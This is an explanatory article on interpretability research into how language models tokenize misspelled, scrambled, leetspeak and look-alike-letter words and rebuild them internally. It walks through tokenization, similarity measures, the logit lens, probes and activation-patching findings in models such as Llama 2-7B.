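# How language models internally recover the meaning of misspelled, scrambled and leetspeak words

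## What a misspelling changes in a language model's input

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the network processes it. Typos, shuffled letters and digits in place of letters all change the tokens, but the models usually answer as though the spelling had been correct. Since late 2024, researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks, have been trying to find out whether a misspelled word ends up with the same internal representation as the correct one, and which parts of the network bring that about. The answer also matters for safety, because some people misspell words on purpose to get past a filter.

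### How text becomes tokens

Neural translation systems once used a fixed list of whole words, typically 30,000 to 50,000, and needed a separate dictionary for other words. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) removed this limit by adapting byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm from 1994. The adapted algorithm keeps frequent words as single units and splits rare words into smaller units from the list. Most of today's language models use it.

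Byte-pair encoding has a learning stage and an encoding stage. Learning starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through the toy text "set new new renew reset renew". The pair "n" and "e" occurs four times, and no pair occurs more often, so "ne" becomes a unit. Next "ne" and "w" merge into "new". After eight merges the vocabulary holds "new", "renew" and "set" as single units, along with the prefix "re". Merges never cross a word boundary, and the space before a word usually counts as part of the word. Real tokenizers perform tens of thousands of merges and have vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, enough to give most English words a token each.

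To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits each word into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, regardless of how often a string occurs in the new text. With the toy vocabulary, "renew" becomes one token. If its last two letters are swapped, no "n" stands before an "e", so the merges that build "new" never apply, and "renwe" becomes four tokens, "re", "n", "w" and "e".

The same thing happens in real vocabularies. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts from the phrase "a young swan". The word "young" is one token, but adding an e to make "youneg" produces two, "you" and "neg". The e separates the n from the g, so no merge can join those two letters, and the replay of merges ends with other strings that were frequent when the tokenizer learned its vocabulary.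 The first is the token that ordinarily stands for the pronoun "you".

Different tokenizers split the same misspelled word in different places. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, includes the example "doctro", a typo for "doctor". Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits it into "do", "ct", and "ro", the Tekken tokenizer into "doct" and "ro", and the tokenizer of the multilingual model mBERT into "doc" and "tro". All three have a single token for "doctor".

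Many correctly spelled words also split into several tokens. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) lists "bury", which becomes "b" and "ury", and "Ostriches", which becomes "O", "str", "ich" and "es". Capitalization can also cause a split. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "anyhow", which is one token in the middle of a sentence but two, "Any" and "how", at the start of one. Some misspellings, meanwhile, may not split at all. Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from string counts rather than a dictionary, so a common enough misspelling could have its own token. A typo can also produce another real word, as when "casual" becomes "causal".

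The replay always gives the same result for the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this result the canonical tokenization. The vocabulary allows many others. The word "cat" with its leading space could be one token, or a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at", and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. In ordinary use a model receives only the canonical tokenization.

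### From tokens to hidden states

The network receives each token as a number rather than as letters. In an illustration from Jurafsky and Martin, the words "thanks for all the" become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The network first uses the number to look up the token's row in a large table. The row holds a vector called an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which is all the network initially has for the token. Training sets the values in the embeddings. Nothing in the table's design gives similar embeddings to tokens with similar spellings, so the embeddings of the tokens in "young" and "youneg" are only as close as training makes them.

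Even a correctly spelled word can be split into tokens in many ways. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists how GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" with different capitalization and with a space or punctuation mark in front. The variants use 22 distinct tokens, and a model has to learn that all of these sequences stand for the same word. The paper proposes adding spelling information to each token's starting vector by mixing in vectors for the token's first 16 bytes (a plain English letter takes one byte). Standard models don't do this, and *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) traces their knowledge of a token's letters largely to computation in later layers.

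Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the starting vectors through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer updates the vector at every position (the place of one token in the sequence), first with an attention step and then with a feed-forward step.

Attention lets one position draw on others. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. It scores how well the query at position i matches the key at position j, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. After some scaling it converts the scores into weights, written α(i,j), that are positive and add up to one. The output at position i is the weighted sum of the values v:

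a(i) = α(i,1)·v(1) + α(i,2)·v(2) + … + α(i,i)·v(i)

The sum stops at i because the network sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. It does this because the model is trained to predict the next token, and attending to later positions would reveal that token. Information therefore flows only from earlier positions to later ones. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned parameters.

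The feed-forward step works on one position at a time. It expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result to the original length. Researchers often call the entries of the expanded vector "neurons". Each layer has its own learned weights, which it uses at every position.

Both steps add their output to the existing vector and leave the old content in the sum. With normalization left out, the update in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) is

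h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is the attention output and f the feed-forward output. The vector h(i, l) is the hidden state. It begins as the starting vector, and each layer adds to it. Its role shifts on the way up. In the lower layers, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the hidden state mostly represents the current token, while near the top it mostly represents the token that is likely to come next. The hidden state for a correctly spelled "young" is therefore a moving target, and any comparison with "youneg" has to specify the layer.

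Attention is the only step that moves information between positions; the feed-forward and normalization steps process each position separately. *Sightline* (2026) notes an exception in hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that also move information between positions.

The phrase "a youneg swan" is split into the tokens "a", "you", "neg" and "swan". At every layer, the hidden state at "you" can depend only on "a" and "you", so it cannot mark "you" as the start of a misspelled "young". The hidden state at "neg" is the first that can depend on all the letters of the word. The Llama 3.2 tokenizer splits "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro", so the first such position is "ro". It can draw on "do" and "ct" directly and, from the second layer on, also on information that "ct" has already taken from "do". This is why most studies of split words examine the last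 token. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) uses the term detokenization for the process by which a model combines the tokens of a split word into one word-level representation, and locates the result at the last token.

The space before the next word is part of the next token, so the hidden state at "neg" cannot depend on whether the word is over. The same holds for a correctly spelled "young", which might yet turn into "youngster". Words before the misspelling can affect the hidden state at "neg". The word "swan" may be the best clue in the phrase to what "youneg" was meant to be, but it can affect only the hidden states at its own position and later ones.

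### Ways to alter a word

The clean form of a word is its correct spelling, and an altered form is any changed version of it. Tsuji and colleagues follow the usual scheme for typing errors, which has four operations, namely insertion, deletion, substitution and reordering. Experimenters generate such errors automatically. Kaplan and colleagues swap two adjacent characters, delete one or insert one at random, while Tsuji and colleagues insert a random letter or digit into the words that matter most for the task, turning "a young swan" into "a youneg s5wan".

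Typoglycemia is the shuffling of all the inner letters of a word while the first and last stay in place. Tsuji and colleagues class it as a reordering, but *Word Form Matters* (2025) studies it separately. The separate treatment makes sense because a thorough shuffle destroys nearly all of a word's letter sequences, so the tokens of the scrambled word may have little in common with those of the original or any of its parts. Swapping two neighbouring letters in a long word leaves most of the sequences intact, along with many of the merges.

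Leetspeak replaces letters with digits or symbols of similar shape, as in "y0ung" or "5wan". In "5wan" the 5 replaces the s, whereas the "s5wan" above keeps all four letters of "swan" and adds a 5. A human reader can recover the missing s because the 5 looks like it or because they know the convention. A tokenizer works on character codes and has no access to shapes. Many tokenizers also split text by fixed rules before merging, for instance at punctuation marks and around numbers. If those rules separate digits from letters, the zero in "y0ung" creates a boundary inside the word that no merge can cross.

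Look-alike letters are the extreme case, since a person may not notice them at all. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" can look identical on a screen, but Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives them different numbers. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, the Latin letter takes one byte and the Cyrillic letter takes two. Tokenizers generally run byte-pair encoding on the bytes, so the merges that build an English word from Latin letters do not apply when one of the letters is Cyrillic.

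The remaining alteration splits a word into different tokens without changing its spelling. A researcher can bypass the tokenizer and give the network "young" as "y" and "oung", or letter by letter. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) distinguishes typos, which change the visible text, from different splits, which change only its segmentation. Ordinary users never produce such splits, because the tokenizer always returns the canonical one, but they are useful as a control. The pair "you", "neg" has one more token than "young" and also contains a wrong letter, while "y", "oung" differs only in the extra token. Tsuji and colleagues built a set of inputs like this, splitting each clean word into as many tokens as its misspelled counterpart, so that they could tell a response to the error from a response to fragmentation.

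The single token "young", the pair "y", "oung" and the pair "you", "neg" have no starting vector in common, so the network must compute anything they share at a later layer. For "youneg", attention has to bring information from "you" to "neg", and a further step has to turn the combination into a vector that resembles the starting vector of "young". A sensible answer to the whole prompt is weak evidence that this happened, since "swan" and the rest of the sentence might be enough to produce it. A more precise question is whether the hidden state at "neg" comes to represent the identity or meaning of "young", which is called recovery, and if so, at which layer and through which components.

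## How to tell whether two spellings have the same internal representation

The claim that a model represents "youneg" and "young" the same way can mean four things. The two hidden states may be close together as vectors. The word "young" may be recoverable from the hidden state at "neg" alone. The model's later layers may use that information. Or the model may behave as it would have after the correct spelling. Some of these can be true without the others, since a word may be recoverable from a vector that no later layer uses. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic groups, distinguishes similar properties in its title. Studies of altered words test each claim with a different method.

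### Are the vectors close?

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the same sum of products that attention uses for its scores, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

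For scrambled words, *Word Form Matters* computes this cosine at every layer l and names it the Semantic Reconstruction Score, or SemRecScore:

SemRecScore(l) = cos( h(clean, l), h(scrambled, l) )

h(clean, l) is the hidden state of the clean word after layer l, and h(scrambled, l) is the hidden state at the last token of the scrambled word. The paper uses only words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer keeps as a single token, such as "relationship", which is scrambled to "relatinioshp".

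Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, use a similar score, canonicity, for correctly spelled words that they split artificially, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble":

canonicity = cos( h(clean, n−2), h(split, n−2) )

Layers are numbered from zero, so in a model with n layers, layer n−2 is the next-to-last. The main model, Meta's Llama 2-7B, has 32 layers, so its next-to-last layer is layer 30.

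The cosine between two raw hidden states can be badly misleading, because hidden states in the same layer tend to share a large common component that raises the cosine even for unrelated words. Suppose the hidden states are (10, 1, 0) for the clean word, (10, 0.9, 0.4) for its misspelling and (10, −1, 0) for an unrelated word. The clean word's cosine is 0.999 with the misspelling and 0.98 with the unrelated word. If the average hidden state in this layer is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.9, 0.4) and (0, −1, 0). The clean word's cosine is then 0.91 with the misspelling and −1 with the unrelated word.

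In real models, even unrelated words can have a high cosine, a problem called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the geometry behind such numbers. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, the average word type's distance from the centre of the cloud of word vectors is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin. In the last layer, this ratio is only 0.3. If words scatter around the centre in unrelated directions, a ratio r implies a typical cosine of about 1/(1 + r²), which is 0.61 for the earlier layers and 0.92 for the last.

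The baseline also differs a good deal between models. In one layer of the small model Pythia-160m, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found a mean cosine of 0.36 between cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after centering. In several models of Alibaba's Qwen family, unrelated questions have cosines above 0.90, according to *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). The baseline can also change with depth within a model. In Llama models, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that similarity between words is fairly stable in the central layers and rises again towards the end. So a SemRecScore could rise in the last layers because the baseline does.

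Several methods correct for this. Ethayarajh computes the average cosine between randomly sampled words in each layer and subtracts it. He gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have a cosine of 0.95. If two random words average 0.99, the word's own vectors are less similar to each other than those of random words. In the three-entry example, with the unrelated pair as the baseline, subtraction leaves the misspelling with 0.019, while a perfect match would leave 0.020. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* therefore also divides by 1 minus the baseline, which turns the 0.019 into 0.96.

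Subtracting the average vector, as in the example, is a third option, but it doesn't always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* found that this raised the correlation it was studying from 0.185 to 0.301 over all pairs of demographic groups, but lowered it among pairs of the same type, which were the pairs the task had to separate. For misspellings, the equivalent hard case is a similar word. A study claiming that "youneg" has become "young" would be more convincing if it compared "youneg" with "younger" as well as with an unrelated word.

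Centering also doesn't correct for dimensions whose values vary widely from token to token. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five such "rogue" dimensions, out of 768, dominated the cosine in the later layers of GPT-2 and three other models of that period. When they removed the top three from GPT-2's last layer, cosines computed from the remaining dimensions explained only 23% of the variance in the original cosines. They also set dimensions to zero one at a time and found that those dominating the cosine were not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions. The rogue dimensions did correlate strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. The position effect could distort comparisons between spellings, because the last token of "youneg" comes one position later than "young" would. To correct for rogue dimensions, they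 standardize the representations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Newer models may not have the same position effect, since many of them encode position differently.

Neither of the two main scores has a proper baseline. *Word Form Matters* reports no cosine for unrelated words, so its final score of 0.5 for fully scrambled words could mean they are halfway to recovery, or it could be roughly what any two words get. The natural baseline would be the cosine between the clean word and the last token of another word's scrambled form, at the same layer. Busigin and Pinter don't report an unrelated-word baseline for canonicity either, but one of their experiments comes close. It compares the state of one split word with the clean state of another word, and the average is 0.41 to 0.44. The two words in each pair share a token, which may raise the average,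 but the result still suggests that canonicity in Llama 2-7B effectively runs from about 0.4 to 1.

### Can the word be read from the vector?

A method that asks which word a hidden state resembles most has a baseline built in, because the clean word must beat all the others. The logit lens works this way. Kaplan and colleagues take the hidden state h at the last token of a split or misspelled word and find the vocabulary token t whose embedding e(t) aligns with it best:

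reading(h) = the token t with the largest h · e(t)

A word counts as recovered at a given layer only if the clean word scores highest there. The original logit lens uses the model's output vectors to score candidates for the next token. Kaplan and colleagues use the input embeddings because they want to identify the current word. As a check on words split before an ending such as "ing", they repeated the measurement with cosines instead of dot products and got nearly the same curve across layers.

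A reading can fail even when the model hasn't lost the word, because the lens finds "young" only if a middle layer stores it in roughly the direction of its embedding. Late layers are also harder to read because they turn to predicting the next token. Kaplan and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why retrieval in Llama 2-7B peaks around the middle of the network and then declines. One way around this is to count a word as recovered if the reading succeeds at any layer. For artificially split words, that raises the rate from just over 80% at the best single layer to 93.2%, but it also gives every word 32 chances to succeed instead of one.

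The logit lens can only find words that have a token of their own. For words split into several tokens, Kaplan and colleagues use Patchscopes, an existing technique that uses the model to decode a hidden state into text. They insert the hidden state in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and count the word as recovered if the model writes out all its original tokens. This test doesn't depend on any particular direction in the vector space, but the inserted vector passes through the network a second time, and that pass might finish a reconstruction that the first left incomplete. With a typo, the model could either repeat "youneg" or correct it to "young", and only the correction would show that it had recovered the clean form.

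Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, apply the lens to whole texts that they feed to a model letter by letter. At each layer they take the top five readings at every position and pool them. Their word recovery score is

R(l) = (distinct canonical tokens of the text found in the pool at layer l) / (distinct canonical tokens of the text)

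For "What is natural gas?", a score of 0.8 would mean that four of the five canonical tokens, counting the question mark, appeared somewhere in the pool. Because the pool ignores position, a word can count as recovered when the model has only predicted it. For example, a model may already predict "gas" at the final "l" of "natural", and if "gas" is among the top five readings there, it counts before the model has received any of its letters. A text of 100 characters also puts up to 500 readings into the pool, so common words have many chances to appear.

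Yang and colleagues test for the position problem. When they accept a reading only from within the word's own letters, the scores drop slightly and the pattern across layers stays the same. In one of their models, Google's Gemma-2-9B, they also varied the number of readings per position from 1 to 20, which mainly changed the height of the curves. They don't compare the scores with those of words absent from the text. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) shows how to do this. It searches the hidden states of a model that processes speech for the written form of a spoken word, then runs the same search for a control word of matched frequency.

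Probes are more flexible, since a researcher can train one to detect almost any property. The nearest-neighbour probe of Kaplan and colleagues stores the hidden states of thousands of real words and of nonwords made by shuffling tokens between words. It labels a new state by the four stored states nearest to it in straight-line distance. Its accuracy, against a chance level of 50%, was 89% at the last token and only 61% at the second-to-last token of longer words, which is good evidence that the result depends on the word being complete. However, the probe shows only that the model distinguishes words from nonwords, so a high "word" score for "youneg" would not show whether the model took it for "young".

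A probe can also memorize its training examples. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on the same states with shuffled labels. This probe should do no better than chance on new data. *SubTokenTest* (2026) uses this control when probing for the letters of a word, and finds less letter information in the states of words with typos than in those of normal words. Busigin and Pinter use it for a probe that predicts, from an early layer, whether a split word will end up with high canonicity. Their probe is a single direction, the difference between the average states of successful and failed splits. It ranks a random successful split above a random failed one 94% of the time, compared with about half the time when the labels are shuffled. They trained and tested it only on the top and bottom fifths, so the 94% doesn't cover the intermediate cases, which are presumably harder.

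### Does the model use it?

Readable information may still play no part in what the model does next. To find out, researchers have to intervene in the computation.

In activation patching they run the model on two inputs and copy an internal value from the first run (the source) into the second (the target). Busigin and Pinter pair splits that share a token. In one pair, "po" and "or" reach a state close to that of "poor", while "err" and "or" fail to reach that of "error". They copy the output of one component from the "poor" run into the "error" run, let the run finish, and measure how far the final state has moved towards "poor":

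gap closed = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is a cosine with the clean state of "poor". Averaged over all such pairs, patching one early attention output raised the cosine from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the source run, so the patch closed 0.25/0.47, or 53%, of the gap. Patching in the same output from an unrelated word closed 8%. The patch also raised the share of cases where the model's top next-token prediction matched the one for the clean source word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 3.9% for the unrelated word. This makes canonicity considerably more credible, since changing the component that raises it also changes the predictions.

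Ablation instead removes part of the model's computation and measures the effect. Kaplan and colleagues zeroed the feed-forward updates that the logit lens decoded as the whole word, and retrieval of the word fell from 85% to 18%. This result is a little circular, because they used the same lens to choose the updates and score the outcome. Their second test avoids this by asking the model for the capital of a country whose name they had split in two. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41%, but only to 74% when they removed the same number of random updates. So 14 points of the drop come from removing updates of any kind, and the other 33 points are a better estimate of the effect of losing the word.

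Yang and colleagues remove a direction instead of a component. At every position within the word, they replace the hidden state h with

h − (h · w) w

where w is the output vector of the canonical token. The formula removes exactly the part of h that lies along w if w has length 1. Accuracy drops sharply when the removal starts in the early layers and hardly at all when it starts late, which they take as evidence that the model needs the recovered words early on.

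The evidence is weaker than it looks, mainly because a removal that starts at layer 2 repeats at every later layer, so it is applied at 18 more layers than one that starts at layer 20. The paper reports no control that removes a random direction the same number of times. The recovery score also uses input embeddings, while the removal uses output vectors. These are the same in Gemma-2-9B but differ in Qwen2.5-7B, so in Qwen the intervention deletes a different direction from the one the score detected.

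### Does the model behave the same afterwards?

After any text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. If p(t) is the probability of token t after the clean word and q(t) its probability after the altered one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two predictions are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is zero only when the predictions are identical. Top-1 agreement is a cruder measure that records whether the most probable next token is the same in both cases.

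When two spellings lead to the same prediction within a sentence, the context may be more responsible than the word. To avoid this, Busigin and Pinter validated canonicity by giving Llama 2-7B the word and nothing else. They ran every possible two-token split of 8,933 words and ranked the splits by canonicity. In the top fifth, where canonicity averaged 0.97, the top prediction matched that of the clean word 78% of the time, and the KL divergence was 0.09. In the bottom fifth, where canonicity averaged 0.65, the top prediction matched 24% of the time, and the KL divergence was 1.86.

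Some examples change only how a word is split into tokens. The model predicts "ate" after the clean token "corpor" and also after "cor" plus "por", which has a canonicity of 0.95. After "corpo" plus "r", the canonicity is 0.33 and the model predicts "ison" or "lub", as though the "r" had started a new word. These are extreme cases, chosen from the words with the widest gaps, but they show how a low score can affect the model's predictions.

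The correlation is strong, but part of it results from the choice of layer. Only one layer separates the canonicity measurement from the model's output, so two nearly identical states there can hardly produce very different predictions. A late-layer cosine may also reflect the model's prediction of the next word more than the word it has just processed. "Young" and "little" can precede many of the same nouns, and their late states could be close for that reason alone. Canonicity is best understood as measuring whether the model continues as if the word had been whole. It also requires a clean form with its own token, which excludes most rare words and names. Busigin and Pinter point out that a state far from the clean one might still support the right computation in another form.

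The validation of SemRecScore is much weaker. *Word Form Matters* shuffles each word at five scramble ratios, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and compares pairs of versions of the same word. For ratios i and j, let S be the SemRecScore at the final layer and D the KL divergence from the predictions for the clean text. The Negative Correlation Rate, or NegCorrRate, is the share of pairs for which

(S(i) − S(j)) · (D(i) − D(j)) < 0

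In such a pair, the version with the lower score also has the larger divergence. The paper computes the rate separately for each difference between i and j. The rate rises steeply at small differences and approaches 1 as the difference approaches 1. The paper presents this as support for the score.

The score and the divergence both change with scrambling, so almost any measure that declines as a word becomes more scrambled would do well on this test. Even a count of the letters still in their original places, which involves no model, would probably do well. The unscrambled version also has a score of 1 and a divergence of 0 by definition, so any pair that includes it automatically comes out negative. That is one pair in four at a scrambling difference of 0.25, one in three at 0.5, one in two at 0.75, and the only pair at 1. NegCorrRate would therefore rise towards 1 even if the scrambled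 versions were given random scores below 1, reaching about 63%, 67%, 75% and 100% at these differences.

The test also measures SemRecScore at the final layer, but in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined, the link between cosine and behaviour strengthened with depth, peaked near the next-to-last layer and dropped sharply at the last one. A more informative check would hold the scramble ratio fixed, measure the score one layer earlier, and test whether the words or shuffles with higher scores also have smaller divergences.

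## How models rebuild a word from correctly spelled fragments

To recover "young" from "you" and "neg", a model has to join the pieces and cope with a wrong letter. Correctly spelled splits such as "y" and "oung" require only the joining, and most of what researchers know about the mechanism comes from them. Performance on these splits is also a rough upper limit for performance on typos, since a model that can't rejoin the correct letters is unlikely to do better when some are wrong.

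### Finding the whole word at its last token

Kaplan and colleagues' word probe also shows where in Llama 2-7B the difference between words and nonwords arises. In the first layers, the hidden states at the last token hardly distinguish the two, but they separate between layers 2 and 6. The probe's accuracy reaches 89% at layer 13 and drops slightly after layer 20. The nonwords keep each token in a position it usually fills, with "ing" still at the end, so a familiar ending alone can't identify the real words.

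The real words the probe rejected were often rare or odd, such as "Unitarianism" and "killy", while the nonwords it accepted looked like English, such as "nonwith" and "quadruropic". These mistakes would fit a network that has stored only some words about as well as one that represents word-likeness as a matter of degree.

The logit lens shows more, because it identifies the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took English Wikipedia text, cut single-token words at random into two to five pieces, and gave the model each cut word after the 100 tokens that preceded it. Applied to the hidden state at the last piece, the lens starts to find the whole word after layer 4. It finds most words from layer 8 on, with a peak of just over 80% at layer 15. Without the preceding text the rates were only slightly lower, so the model gets the word mainly from its pieces. Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B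 show a similar curve.

Words that the tokenizer always splits are a harder test. With Patchscopes, Kaplan and colleagues got Llama 2-7B to write out the complete word in 64% of cases when the hidden state came from layers 5 to 7, and in 77.4% of cases for at least one layer. They take the failures on the other 22.6% as a hint that the model's inner vocabulary doesn't cover these words. The failures could also occur if the hidden state carries the meaning but not the exact spelling, since the test requires the model to produce every original token in order.

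They also tried to use the fused states as new vocabulary. For each multi-token word that passed the Patchscopes test, they took the hidden state from the earliest successful layer, mapped it into the input embedding space, and adjusted it in a short training run with the rest of the model frozen. They then gave the model this single vector in place of the word's tokens. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original model. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when they built the new vector from the average of the word's token embeddings instead. On Arabic text, the averaged embeddings gave 21.1% accuracy and the fused states gave 53.2%. This is better evidence than any readout that the hidden state at the last token can stand in for the word, but it applies only to words that had already passed a test of the same thing.

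### How the pieces come together

In a word such as "unhappiness", which may split into "un", "h" and "appiness", attention has to bring information from the first two pieces to the position of the third. Kaplan and colleagues compared how strongly the second token of 5,571 two-token words attends to the first with how strongly a single-token word attends to the token before it. In Llama 2-7B, the second token attends to its predecessor significantly more than a single-token word does in layers 1 and 2, but less from layer 3 to layer 17. The last token of a word seems to gather information from the earlier tokens in the first layers and then mostly stop attending to them.

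Some of this behaviour is visible in the trained weights before the model processes any text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the first attention layer of GPT-2, in which each starting vector is the sum of a token embedding e and a position embedding p. Because of that sum, the score that decides how strongly position i attends to position j breaks up into separate terms. One of them depends on the two tokens and hardly on where they stand:

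T(i,j) = e(i) · W · e(j) / (σ(i) σ(j))

W combines the head's query and key weights, and σ is the scaling factor from the normalization step. Kamoda and colleagues could compute this term for any two tokens in the vocabulary. For "iens", the token with the highest score in two of the heads is "sap", which completes "sapiens". For "tarian", it is "Liber". In the best head, tokens that form real pairs with a given token outscore other tokens 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The position terms add a preference for nearby tokens, so the layer favours earlier tokens that are both close to the current token and often paired with it.

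The partners can also come from different words. For "Jackson", the same head's top candidates include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", which suggests that this layer treats names and phrases much as it treats split words. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. As Kaplan and colleagues describe that work, the model "forgets" the preceding tokens at the end of a multi-token word or multi-word name, but not when the current word is a single token. Since each layer can only add to the hidden state, a layer can erase earlier content only by writing something that cancels it. Token erasure therefore suggests that the network replaces the fragments with something else, but doesn't show what.

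Attention weights and scores show which tokens a head draws on, but not what it takes from them or whether that matters. Busigin and Pinter designed their activation patching to answer this. Some pairs of successful and failed splits share their last token, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Any difference between "poor" and "error" at that position must have come from the first token through attention. Other pairs share the first token, such as "fo" + "lder", which reaches a canonicity of 0.94, and "fo" + "od", which reaches only 0.51. Attention can bring in nearly the same information in both cases, so the difference must arise when the network combines that information with the last token.

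They collected more than 6,000 pairs of each type for Llama 2-7B. Where the two splits share the last token, patching any component before layer 1 has no effect. Patching layer 1's attention output closes 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. To check whether early attention does this with any two neighbouring tokens, they repeated the patch with ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, it closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8% for split ones. The patch leaves about half the gap open, possibly because later layers of the "error" run still draw on "err", which the patch doesn't change.

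Three attention heads account for most of the effect. Head 27 closes 17% of the gap by itself, heads 24 and 28 close 7% as a pair, and all three together close 39%, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. The effect comes from the content they bring from the first token, since patching the queries, the keys or the attention weights changes almost nothing. That content points only faintly towards the whole word, with an average cosine of 0.053 to the word's embedding. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so the signal is real but very small. Layer 1's attention makes a small contribution at the last position that depends on the first token, rather than delivering the whole word there.

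The feed-forward step supplies the rest. In pairs that share the first token, patching layer 1's attention output closed 1% of the gap, while patching its feed-forward output closed 53%. When Busigin and Pinter set that feed-forward output to zero at the last position of successfully rebuilt words, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Switching off layer 0's feed-forward step lowered it about as much, so the process also needs layer 0, although successful and failed splits diverge in layer 1. Switching off a feed-forward step after layer 3 made almost no difference.

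A model can fail to rebuild a word split into its stem and suffix, yet succeed when the same word is split elsewhere. Llama 2-7B rebuilds "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced" and continues with words such as "technology". It fails with "advance" and "d", and its predictions include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". Similarly, "shown" fails as "show" plus "n" but succeeds as "sh" plus "own". A final token that often begins other words appears to make rebuilding harder, even when the tokens before it spell a complete and related word.

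### Longer words and other architectures

Models need more layers to rebuild words split into more pieces, but the number of layers grows slowly. Busigin and Pinter extended the pairs to words of up to six pieces that differ only in the first, such as "anticipation" and "participation", which both end in "ic", "ipa" and "tion". They then patched the whole hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time. For two-piece words, the state after layer 2 is enough to close 80% of the gap. Three-piece words reach this point at layer 5, and six-piece words at layer 6.

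The middle pieces shorten the route because they pass information along. Overwriting the states at the middle positions with those of the failed word lowered canonicity at the last position, by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each middle position matters for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step towards the end of the word. A word that a typo breaks into five tokens therefore probably takes a few more layers to rebuild than one broken into two, even before the wrong letter has any effect.

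The same two steps, attention followed by feed-forward composition, appeared in all twelve models the authors tested, but took more layers in some than in others. Six of the models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position, so that the score between two tokens reflects the distance between them. The authors give a range of 1 to 5 layers for these models, and all six had closed 80% of the gap by layer 3 for words in two pieces. The five models with learned position embeddings, which add a trained vector for each absolute position, took until layers 5 to 10. BLOOM, which instead subtracts a penalty for distance from the score, reached 80% at layer 5 but needed many more layers for longer words.

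The models also differ in other ways, but GPT-J and GPT-Neo come close to a controlled comparison because they share a tokenizer and training data. GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reaches 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, doesn't reach it until layer 5. GPT-J is also more than four times the size of GPT-Neo, but size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Pythia-410M, the smallest of the twelve models, uses rotary encoding and needs only three layers.

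Busigin and Pinter suspect, but haven't tested, that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first work out relative distance from absolute coordinates. Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2's weights complicates this idea, because the model's learned positions already produce a preference for nearby tokens in the first layer, and its heads already favour the right partners. Yet in the two larger GPT-2 models in the patching study, the first two layers together closed only 2.3% of the gap. Either a mild preference for nearby tokens is not selective enough, or the heads find the right token early but the network doesn't use the information they copy from it until later.

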